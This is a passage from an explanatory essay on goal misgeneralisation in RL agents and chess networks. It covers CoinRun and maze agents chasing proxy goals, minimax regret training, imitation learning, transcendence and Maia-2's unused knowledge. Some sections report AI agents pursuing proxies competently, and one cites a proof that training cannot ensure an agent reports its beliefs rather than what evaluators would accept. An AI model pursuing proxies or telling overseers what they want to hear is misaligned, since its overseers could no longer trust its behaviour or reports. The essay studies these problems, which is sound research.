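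If the same moves are optimal under two rewards in every position, we don't need to know which one a system is pursuing to predict what it will do. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a distinction by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh. Rewards are "representationally" unidentifiable when they rank all policies alike, as they do after a change of scale. They are "experimentally" unidentifiable when the observed behaviour is optimal under both, but some unobserved situation would separate them. For example, an agent that always finds cheese in the same corner may be pursuing the cheese or the corner, and moving the cheese can show which.

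Moving the cheese reveals an agent's goal only if the observer knows something about the agent's skill. Without that knowledge, a chess player who leaves her queen where a pawn can take it and goes on to lose may be a poor player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. In *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) treat a policy as the product of a goal and a planner that turns goals into actions, and show that many pairs yield exactly the same policy. For example, a planner that perfectly maximizes a reward acts just like one that perfectly minimizes the opposite reward. Choosing the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem, because absurd explanations like these are among the simplest.

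The mouse that always runs from the cheese illustrates the same symmetry, since it scores a full bit on MacDermott and colleagues' measure for the goal of reaching the cheese. In practice, people resolve this ambiguity by assuming that skill carries over from one position to the next. A network that finds long forced mates in a thousand positions is probably competent in the next one too. This assumption is reasonable for chess networks, but the moves themselves do not prove it.

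### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Even complete knowledge of an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do somewhere new, because its choices also depend on what it believes about the world. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out exactly how much an observer can infer under assumptions that strongly favour the observer. They assume that the agent acts as if guided by a causal model of its environment, that it always picks the action with the highest expected utility under that model, and that the observer can see the utility it gets. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of every available decision in the training environment, and that the training data include some cases of each decision.

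The running example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients belong to five equally common types that nobody can observe, and each patient has a blood pressure reading of either 0 or 1. The AI will later treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes the reading at 1. The table gives the outcomes in training, then the outcomes that two causal models predict for patients taking the second drug.

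| Type | Reading in training | A works | B works | Model 1, reading fixed: A / B | Model 2, reading fixed: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no | yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes | no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes | yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no | no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Success rate | | 40% | 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

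Both models fit the training data perfectly. They make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose reading was already 1, and different predictions for everyone else. An agent with model 1 will keep choosing B, the better treatment in training, while an agent with model 2 will switch to A. We can't tell from an agent's past behaviour which model it has.

Bellot and colleagues' main theorem gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule a decision out. When the outcome is simply good or bad and the agent has no further information about the case, the agent is certain to prefer decision $d$ to decision $d^*$ if and only if

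$$P_d(z,\ \text{good}) + P_{d^*}(z,\ \text{bad}) > 1$$

where $z$ is the value that the new environment imposes, and each term is the share of training cases under that decision with this value and this outcome. The reasoning compares a worst case with a best case. At worst, $d$ works only where it was seen to work with the value at $z$. At best, $d^*$ fails only where it was seen to fail with the value at $z$. If $d$ still comes out ahead, every model that fits the data favours it. For B against A the sum is $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$, and for A against B it is $0.2 + 0 = 0.2$, so the observer can rule out neither. If 90% of the training patients had already had a reading of 1, and B had cured all of them and A none (invented numbers), the sum would be 1.8 and the observer could be sure that the agent would not choose A.

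Watching an agent that is grounded in several environments tightens these limits. But if the observer knows only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, the agent's past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

These results assume that the observer knows the agent's goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has learned a proxy, a goal that was only correlated with the measured one in training. The observer can again rule out nothing unless they assume something about how closely the two goals are related. In the medical example, the guaranteed difference in expected utility between B and A is −0.4 when the goal is known. It falls to −0.64 if the agent's idea of health agrees with the measured one in at least 90% of the cases measured as healthy, and to −1, the lowest possible value, if the relationship is unknown.

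The theorems cover which models are possible, but not which are likely. A real network's particular training process may heavily favour some goals over others, and researchers can find out which only by running experiments.

### CoinRun: the coin and the end of the level

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, an arcade-style game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent saw only pixels, and it earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin lay in a random reachable spot.

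The agent's skill at dodging obstacles carried over to the new levels, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. "Move right" now predicted its behaviour better than "get the coin", although the reward had always been for getting the coin.

When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, so that going right no longer guaranteed getting it, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. More randomisation helped further. Training on 100,000 levels had not prevented the problem, because those levels varied in almost everything except where the coin was.

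Behaviour that fits the goal "move right" can also fit others, such as "go to the wall". To distinguish these two, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, also produces a value estimate, which was highest just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to it. So the policy's behavioural goal was to move right, but the value estimate didn't match that goal, and neither matched the intended one. An AlphaZero-style chess network also outputs both a policy and a value estimate, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

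Mazes gave similar results. An agent controlling a mouse, trained with the cheese in the top right corner, went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a larger region during training helped, but the agent still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. Another agent was trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials where the line did not block the way, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour counted for more than shape. A third agent had to collect keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was worth having. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent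 the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys displayed in its own inventory.

The agent collects keys much as a chess program might hoard material. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that are achieved more often along the way, and collecting a key or capturing a piece happens much more often than final success.

### Lost competence or a wrong goal

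An agent can fail in an unfamiliar level because it has become helpless there, and that says little about its goal. The 2022 definition of goal misgeneralisation tries to separate the two kinds of failure. According to Langosco and colleagues, a policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its behaviour there looks more like the work of an "agent" than of a "device". Here an agent is something that pursues one of a list of possible rewards, and a device is a fixed rule that turns observations into actions. Both get a probability for the observed path $\tau$:

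$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each reward $R$ and each rule $d$ was beforehand. If $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger on average, the policy counts as goal-directed, and the same calculation indicates which rewards fit it best.

The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they constructed to represent the possible outcomes. The middle columns show negative logarithms, so the explanation with the smaller number is the better one.

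| Path in the new environment | Agent | Device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight to where the target used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| wandering at random until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| straight to the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition classifies these cases correctly, but the sums become infeasible to compute in larger environments, and someone has to supply the list of possible rewards. Langosco and colleagues add that the definition does not naturally fit situations with several agents, which makes it harder to apply to chess and Go.

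Shah and colleagues proposed a broader definition in the same year, which applies to any learning system and adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They count a system as capable of a task if a little further training or a suitable prompt would make it do the task well. Without this condition, a CoinRun agent that could not recognise a coin in mid-level would count as having the wrong goal, even though the problem might be its perception. Their definition concerns the behavioural goal, because it does not require any internal representation of a goal.

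One of their examples shows both kinds of failure in a single agent. The agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world, alongside an expert bot that already knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of competence. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot around the obstacles, even though its observations included its score, which kept falling further below zero.

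Another of their agents gathered apples in a small grid world, where it could also pick up shields against monsters. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and gathered fewer apples as a result. It still gathered some apples, and its behaviour fell between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields when there are monsters", so a learned goal can be partly wrong. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, long enough to include some time without monsters, behaved as intended.

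The problem also occurs without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked dialogues in which a computer prompts a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. When given $6 + 2$, which has no unknowns, Gopher output "What's 6?" before it answered.

### How often does running right find the coin?

An agent that ignores coins still hits many of them, since they often lie on or near the way to the end of the level. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50%, so the agent's score is weak evidence of even a moderate liking for coins.

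With so many levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be luck. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent did better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava, and so travelled further and bumped into more coins. When they watched it play, they saw it jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely in one level, with the coin visible behind it.

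Langosco and colleagues had used a different baseline. To estimate how often an agent that ignores coins would collect one, they measured how often an agent would have collected a coin it could not see. Even the agent that had only ever seen coins at the end missed the coin less often than this baseline. If the baseline is right, the visible coin had some influence on where the agent went. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score differs considerably from the earlier paper's. They report that one of that paper's authors confirmed the difference in baselines and considered Armstrong and colleagues' scoring reasonable.

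The invisible coin seems the better control here, because it removes only the trained agent's sight of the coin and leaves its skill unchanged, whereas the crude program differs from the agent in both. The main finding holds with either control, since nobody disputes that the agent mostly ran past coins. The stronger claim that it had no tendency to go for them is less certain.

Armstrong and colleagues wrote their paper to promote a proprietary method from their company, Aligned AI, so their results with it deserve some caution. The method used unlabelled images from 50 of the new levels to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for the coin. A person then picked the right one, providing a single bit of information. After 100,000 more training steps, compared with the original 200 million, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Because the extra training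 was so short, this result suggests that the agent already had much of the skill needed to fetch the coin, as Shah and colleagues' definition requires.

### Predicting preferences from training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to use an agent's training history to predict which goal it would learn when several fit its training. Their agents moved through small mazes towards an object with a colour (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring). An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for every other step. Some agents trained on one object for 3 million steps. Others did the same and then trained on a second object for another 3 million.

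The first analysis covered 108 agents, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two. Agents that had trained with a worthless distractor object in the maze brought the total to 298. Brown and Young then put each agent into mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, over 100 episodes for each pair. The tests added one colour and two shapes that no agent had trained to reach, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs, each a separate test environment.

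The first 108 agents never had to choose between objects in training, so their choices could have been inconsistent. Brown and Young tested this with the Elo rating system from chess. They treated each choice as a game between two objects, rated every object for each agent, and used the ratings to predict choices they had held back. The higher-rated object was the more popular one in 89.73% of the held-back pairs, compared with about half for guessing. An agent that chose the red cross over the blue ring, and the blue ring over the black plus, would therefore usually choose the red cross over the black plus. These agents behaved as if they had a consistent scale of preferences in situations unlike any they had trained on.

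Shape generally mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross, for example, tended to pursue other crosses more than other red things. Crosses had the strongest effect and the colour black the weakest. The greater effect of shape agrees with earlier work on convolutional networks, the type used here, but Langosco and colleagues saw the reverse with the yellow gem, also in a convolutional network. Whether shape or colour matters more presumably depends on how the objects are drawn and on other details of the set-up.

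After the second stage, agents still had some preference for features they had learned to seek in the first, even if those features had no part in the second goal. When the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature became stronger, and the preference for the second goal's new feature grew less than it would have if that feature had been trained by itself.

Brown and Young's explanation is a small model of training that they call latent policy gradients. It replaces an agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, $w$, one for each feature of the objects. An object with features $\phi$ has the value $v = \phi \cdot S w$, where the matrix $S$ describes how readily the network learns each feature and how far it mixes features up. The higher the value, the more likely the agent is to go for the object. Training on a goal $\phi^{(g)}$ raises the goal's value until it reaches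 a fixed level $1/\tau$, which gives

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - \phi^{(g)} \cdot S w_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi^{(g)} \rVert^2}\; S^{\top}\phi^{(g)}$$

In the simplest case, the network learns all features equally fast and never mixes them up. In this example, with invented numbers, the fixed level is 4. An agent first trains on a red cross, whose value has to rise from 0 to 4. The two features share the increase, so red and cross each get 2. The agent then trains on a red diamond, which already has a value of 2 because it is red. It needs only 2 more, so red rises to 3 and diamond to 1, while cross stays at 2. The agent will therefore tend to choose a blue cross over a blue diamond, although it trained on a diamond most recently. If it had trained only on the red diamond, diamond would have reached 2. The example reproduces three results: the old goal persists,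 the shared feature gets stronger, and the new feature is learned weakly.

The full model has 57 adjustable settings, shared by all 298 agents. It predicted the agents' choices better than Brown and Young's simplified versions, including one that used only the latest stage of training. Settings fitted to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two. However, a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order had a real effect but explained little of the overall variation.

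Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with a single architecture and training method, and no agent went through more than two stages. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. This suits coloured shapes, but the value of winning a game may not be a sum of this kind.

### Training against the worst case

The 2% result in CoinRun suggests training on some situations where the intended goal and the alternative goals call for different behaviour. But designers often do not know what the alternatives are. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for a training method that finds such situations automatically.

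A policy's regret on a level is the best possible expected return there minus the expected return the policy gets. Standard training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax regret training has an adversary choose the levels where the policy has the most regret, and trains the policy to keep that regret small.

Suppose the cheese lies away from the corner in 1% of training levels, and returns run from 0 to 1. A policy that always heads for the corner does perfectly in the other levels, so it loses at most 0.01 on average. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average return, it may stop at this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version in their first theorem: whenever the share of levels that separate the goals is no larger than the margin of error in training, some policy within that margin pursues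 the proxy perfectly and can do very badly after deployment.

An adversary would give the corner-seeking policy only levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the policy's regret would be large. Their second theorem states that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under any mix of levels from the same space. This is because a policy that can see which level it is in can in principle have zero regret on every level, so being within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum means having a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on each one.

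The experiments used three grid worlds, in which a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in a corner, find cheese that usually lay on a dish, or collect keys and open chests. The share of levels in which the intended goal and the proxy called for different behaviour ranged from 0.001% to 10%. With standard training, agents in the corner and chest worlds pursued the proxy when this share was below about 10%. In the dish world, a share of about 1% was enough to produce the intended behaviour. In the corner world, every version of regret-based training produced the intended behaviour at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. Training with the most flexible adversary, which makes new levels by editing existing ones, produced the intended behaviour at every share above zero in all three worlds, provided that the adversary was given the true best return for each level.

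Usually nobody knows the best possible return in a level, so the adversary estimated it from the highest score the agent had ever achieved there. In the chest world, the agent rarely achieved a high score in the levels that mattered. The adversary therefore underestimated the regret in those levels, and the flexible adversary did worse than standard training. The adversary also has to find such levels before it can use them. When none appeared in training, the method worked only if the adversary's edits could create them.

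The theorem also requires that the reward be correct in the unusual levels and that the designers be able to train there. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe a case where these conditions do not both hold. Developers train an AI to answer questions about the weather and want it to be honest even about things they cannot check, such as whether the sun was shining. Training could produce an agent that reports what it believes or one that reports whatever its evaluators would judge to be true. Friedl and colleagues prove that training only on feedback about behaviour cannot guarantee the honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. More varied training would not remove the problem, since their result allows for agents that perform optimally under every change to the environment.

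### From mazes to board games

Chess and Go avoid that last difficulty, because the rules determine who has won and anyone can check. In other respects, it is uncertain whether the maze results apply to board games. The maze experiments show that a network can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward while keeping its skills, but not how often this happens. In most of them, the researchers arranged the training so that a simple proxy would work.

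Material is the most obvious proxy for winning in chess, but it is an imperfect one in self-play. Players who are ahead in material regularly lose, and sacrifices like the knight on g6 win games, so a network trained on results gets regular evidence that capturing pieces is different from winning. The CoinRun agents whose coins sometimes moved got similar evidence. It is not known how much of this evidence a chess network needs, and the thresholds of 1%, 2% and 10% differ even between simple games.

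A goal such as "beat opponents who play as I do" is harder to separate from winning, because in self-play there are no other opponents. The guarantee in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem does not carry over to self-play, because the opponent is a different kind of adversary from the one in the theorem. A self-play opponent does well by reaching positions that are lost for the other side whatever happens next, and in those positions no move causes any regret. Because it is a copy of the network, it also tends to share the network's blind spots.

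It is also harder to test which goal a chess network has learned. A researcher can move a coin in a game, and the agent can see its new position. Separating checkmate from winning requires changing the rules of chess, and a chess network typically has no input that would indicate the change. If the network kept giving checkmate in a variant where checkmate loses, that would show only that it had no information about the new rule, so useful tests have to stay within the normal rules.

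The maze agents also acted without tree search. A full chess program can follow a line of play to the end and score the result by the actual rules, which may correct a policy that leans towards a goal other than winning. Almost all of the experiments used reinforcement learning, whereas a network trained to imitate human games is rewarded for matching human moves rather than for winning.

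## What a system trained on human games aims at

Imitation training rewards a network only for matching human moves. There is nevertheless a plausible argument that such a network comes to have the goal of winning:

1. People mostly choose their moves in order to win.
2. Predicting those moves well requires representing what would win.
3. A network that represents what would win, and outputs moves that bring it about, is pursuing a win.

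### Why people play the moves in the records

Most of the training games come from Lichess, where players gain rating points by winning, so the first premise, that players try to win, is broadly true, with exceptions that matter for training. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, kept only 1.07 billion of 7.95 billion Lichess games to train a chess network. The filters removed games that someone had abandoned or lost on time (24.5% of blitz games end on time), and cut off the remaining games once the player to move had less than 15 seconds left. A player with five seconds left may try to win by making any safe move at once and hoping that the opponent's time runs out first, but a network that receives only the board is trained to copy a move that looks pointless.

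Players who are trying to win also make bad moves, as when a beginner leaves a rook where a bishop can take it. Training therefore rewards the network for reproducing people's limitations along with their attempts to win. The network's strength depends partly on whose games it learns from. Badanin's network reached a rating of 1837 against Stockfish after training on players rated 1800 or more, and 1890 after further training on players rated 2200 or more.

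### What a network learns from transcripts

Karvonen trained a language model on transcripts of 16 million Lichess games. The larger of its two versions has 50 million parameters in 16 layers (successive stages of computation), and 99.8% of its moves were legal. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one had departed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't reciting games from memory.

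Whether a move is legal depends on where the pieces are, so Karvonen trained linear probes to read the board from the model's activations. The probes classified each square as empty or occupied by one of the 12 kinds of piece. They were correct 99.6% of the time in new games, compared with 74.7% for probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

To test whether the model's moves depend on this internal board, Karvonen edited it. In each of 5,000 positions, he chose a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the direction that the probe associated with that piece on that square, leaving the transcript unchanged. If the model used its internal board, it should then play as though the piece had disappeared. After the edit, 92.0% of its moves were legal on a board without the piece. Without the edit, only 40.5% were, and most of the illegal moves were attempts to move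 the removed piece.

The model also contains an estimate of how good the players are. A probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the random network. The model was given no ratings. It presumably learned to estimate skill because strong and weak players make different moves, so the estimate helps it predict the next character.

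These experiments show that imitation can produce internal states that track facts about the game and affect the moves, but neither state represents winning. The closest evidence that a transcript model represents winning comes from *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which trained similar models and drew a map of their last-layer activations. Positions whose outcome was already settled appeared in different parts of the map from opening positions. The map does not show that any move depends on this difference. The transcripts also included the result of each game, so training rewarded the models for predicting who would win, whether or not this helped them predict moves.

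Other models that imitate human players have a separate output for the expected result. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), this output runs from −1 to +1, where each end is a win for one player. A representation of winning inside such a network is weak evidence that predicting human moves requires one, because the network also has to predict the result.

Predicting people's moves must require some information about what is good in a position, since people respond to that. But the counterpart to AlphaGo Zero that was trained on human games predicted those moves better and played worse, which is evidence against a strong version of the second premise.

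### Good predictions from the wrong cue

A network can also predict an expert's actions accurately from cues the expert didn't use. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive by copying a person. Its input is a camera image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The driver brakes because of a pedestrian, but braking lasts a while, so the light is already on in most recorded moments of braking. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which gives low error on the recordings, including those held back from training. On the road, however, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so the network fails to brake for the pedestrian. A second network with the dashboard covered drives well.

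De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, also known as causal confusion. They reproduced it in several simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the input. In Pong, they printed a small number on the screen showing the last action. The network that saw this number had lower error on new recordings of the expert than the network that didn't, but it scored fewer points when it played. They also cite another group's experiment in a realistic driving game. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38 and needed human intervention more than twice as often.

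To fix this, the researchers first train a single network to imitate the expert using random subsets of its inputs, with the rest hidden. Each of the $2^n$ subsets of $n$ inputs is a guess about which inputs the expert used. The researchers then let the network act with different subsets and keep the ones that earn a high total reward, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. In two control tasks, a few dozen trial runs were enough to find the right inputs. The rewards and the expert's new answers both provide information that the recordings lack.

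Researchers have since found the same difficulty in many settings. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) lists some of the names for it, including "feedback-driven covariate shift" and "the copycat problem", in which a network repeats the expert's previous action. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to steer the network towards relevant parts of the image. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds the search for relevant inputs into a robot's training, but notes that trying every combination of inputs is impossible when an image is represented by more than 100,000 numbers.

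Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate two kinds of missing information. In their example, an airline's experts set profit margins using their knowledge of seasons and events, which the data do not record. Ticket prices also vary with operating costs that the experts did not know at the time. An imitator should try to infer the season from past prices, but should not mistake the effect of costs for a decision. Plain imitation does make this mistake. If $h_t$ is the history up to time $t$, $a_t$ the recorded action, $\pi_h$ the best possible imitation of the expert from that history, and $u_t$ the noise, then

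$$\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid h_t] = \pi_h(h_t) + \mathbb{E}[u_t \mid h_t]$$

Imitation training learns the left-hand side. The last term is not zero, because past noise affected the history and is related to present noise. Shao and colleagues remove this term by using only history from at least $k$ steps earlier as a guide, assuming that noise from that long ago is unrelated to present noise.

A chess position contains everything that determines the best move, so this sort of error is less likely than in driving, but it is still possible. A model trained on transcripts could learn to respond to the piece that moved last, since many threats come from it, and then miss a threat from a piece that moved ten turns ago. Players also know how much time they have left, which can affect their moves but which a plain transcript omits.

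Causal confusion is closer to lost competence than to goal misgeneralisation, because the car that never brakes is not skilfully pursuing some other goal. Causal confusion weakens the argument's second premise, because even excellent predictions on held-out games do not show that a network picks moves for the reasons people had.

### Playing at the level the game suggests

Starting a game with 20 random moves can test whether Karvonen's model aims to win or to predict what people would play. A player who wants to win should make the best of the resulting position, but a good predictor should expect more bad moves, because anyone who opened like that is probably a terrible player.

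The larger model scored 69.6% against the weakest level of Stockfish from the normal starting position, counting a draw as half a win. When games began with 20 random moves, its score fell to 16.7%. Karvonen's skill probe classified 99.4% of a sample of such games as played by weak players.

The model may have played worse after random openings only because the positions were unfamiliar, so Karvonen also tested the effect of changing its estimate of the players' skill. He averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak players. He then added a small multiple of the difference, called a skill vector, to the model's activations as it played. This raised its score after random openings from 16.7% to 43.2%, but its score from the normal starting position only from 69.6% to 72.3%. The vector therefore helped mainly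 where the model had estimated that the players were weak, and it recovered about half of the drop caused by the random openings. The rest of the drop may reflect real difficulty with unfamiliar positions or the crudeness of the method.

Subtracting the vector from the activations lowered the model's score in games from the normal starting position to 11.9%, while more than 98% of its moves remained legal. This differs from changing the sign of an engine's scores, which would reverse the engine's goal. Karvonen did not test whether the model was losing skilfully or only playing like a beginner, but the second seems much more likely given how he made the vector.

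The model's own moves can also distort its estimate of skill. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls this kind of error a self-delusion, in which a model that predicts sequences treats its own outputs as evidence about the world. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, retells an example in which an expert knows which box contains a prize and always opens that one. A model trained on the expert's choices, but not told where the prize is, can only pick at random. It then predicts with certainty that its box contains the prize, because the opened box always did in its training data. With two boxes, it is wrong half the time. The correct calculation treats the model's own choice as an intervention, which carries no information about where the prize is.

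In chess, the hidden fact is the player's strength. In an example with invented numbers, a model gives equal probability to a strong and a weak player, and weak players make a certain blunder 20% of the time while strong ones make it 2% of the time. If the model happens to sample the blunder, the probability of a weak player rises to $0.20/(0.20+0.02) \approx 91\%$, so its later moves get worse, even though a player trying to win would have no reason to follow one bad move with others.

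*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) points out that retraining on the correct distribution of actions removes this delusion. Training on recordings first can still be efficient, because it teaches the structure of a task, such as the rules of a game, and the later correction then takes relatively little training.

### Outplaying every player in the data

An imitator can nevertheless become stronger than anyone it imitated. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence and give it an exact definition. Let players $f_1, \dots, f_k$ produce the training data, let $R(f)$ be the average quality of a player's moves on some set of test positions, and let $\hat f$ be the trained model. The model transcends its teachers if

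$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

If every player contributes equally in every position and training works perfectly, the model's move probabilities are the average of the players' probabilities. When the model samples from this average, the expected quality of its moves is the average of the players', which can't exceed that of the best player.

The result changes with the temperature, a number $\tau$ that controls how randomly the program chooses a move. In the usual form, the program raises each move's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities stay the same, and as $\tau$ approaches 0 the program almost always picks the most probable move.

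Suppose half of all positions are openings and half are endgames, and each position has four legal moves, one of which is best. One player always finds the best move in openings and picks at random in endgames. Another does the reverse. Each plays the best move 62.5% of the time. A model trained on both gives the best move a probability of $(1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625$ in every position, and each of the other moves 0.125. At temperature 1 it plays the best move 62.5% of the time, the same as either player. At temperature 0.5 it does so 89% of the time, and near temperature 0 almost 100%.

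Low temperature therefore works like a majority vote, in which different people's mistakes cancel out. Zhang and colleagues prove that it allows transcendence in a general version of this example and for a single expert who sometimes picks a move at random. More generally, a low enough temperature works if and only if always picking the most probable move beats the best teacher.

To test this, they trained models with 50 million parameters on Lichess transcripts from 2023, leaving out players rated above a chosen limit. With limits of 1000 and 1300, the models reached ratings of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. A model limited to 1500 did not surpass its limit. The researchers rated the models from 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, whose ratings they had estimated from games against the Maia bots on Lichess. The models' ratings are therefore approximate, but the error is too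 small to explain the 500-point gain of the model limited to 1000.

Most of the gain from lowering the temperature came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games in which the model limited to 1000 played Stockfish, and compared its moves at the lowest temperature with those it would have sampled at temperature 1. The lower temperature raised the estimated probability of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

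They suggest that the model trained on players rated up to 1500 failed because its training games were less diverse. In positions common enough to compare, those players chose more similar moves than players in the sets with lower limits. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but players rated 1500 may make errors that are more alike, and a vote cannot remove errors that most voters share. The measurements fit this explanation, but three models provide limited evidence for it.

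Playing better than every teacher does not show that a model wants to win rather than just copy, because "play the most popular move" predicts the same improvement without any representation of winning. The improvement also depends on the temperature, which someone sets after training. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and not as evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. The two goals favor different moves in positions where the popular move is bad, and another imitator provides more than a million such positions.

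### Knowledge that weak play leaves unused

The original Maia project trained separate networks for different skill levels. Maia-2 is a single network that takes both players' ratings and the position as input, so a researcher can change the requested skill without changing the position or the weights. It has 11 skill settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found 1,147,280 positions where Maia-2's top-ranked move is a blunder at the lowest setting, then changes to the best move at some higher setting and stays there. They counted a move as a blunder if it reduced the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. In these positions, always choosing the most probable move at the lowest setting does not prevent the blunder, because the blunder is what a typical weak player would do.

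The researchers wanted to know whether the network has less information at low skill settings or uses the same information differently. They wrote exact definitions of 172 chess concepts, each either present or absent on a given board. Most concern a threatened piece on a particular square, such as a piece on e4 with more attackers than defenders. Others cover forks (one piece attacking two), pins, and features such as connected rooks. In 93.6% of the positions, the high-skill move dealt with at least one of these concepts that the low-skill move did not.

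Linear probes detected the concepts with about 96% accuracy at every skill setting. For a typical concept, the standard deviation in accuracy across settings was 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate on activations from the lowest, so the information stays in nearly the same form. When Maia-2 leaves a rook hanging at the lowest setting, its activations usually still encode that the rook is under attack.

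Jiao and colleagues then tested whether this information could support better moves. They retrained only the output layer, which turns the final activations into move probabilities and contains 8.2% of the parameters. For each of 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, they separately trained this layer to choose the best move, which Maia-2 already chose at its highest setting.

| Measure on new positions | Original | Features amplified | Output layer retrained |
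|---|---|---|---|
| Best move, ratings below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| Best move, ratings 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Moves that ignore the concept | 93.7% | 48.6% | 4.1% |
| Blunders | 52.5% | 32.1% | 8.0% |

The last two rows cover the settings at which Maia-2 had not yet switched to the best move. An output layer trained only on activations from the highest setting did nearly as well, reaching 80.0% in the lowest band, so the improvement did not depend on training the layer on low-skill activations.

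The middle column comes from a method that leaves the network's weights alone. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, 16,384 of them in this case. Its loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert H \rVert_0$$

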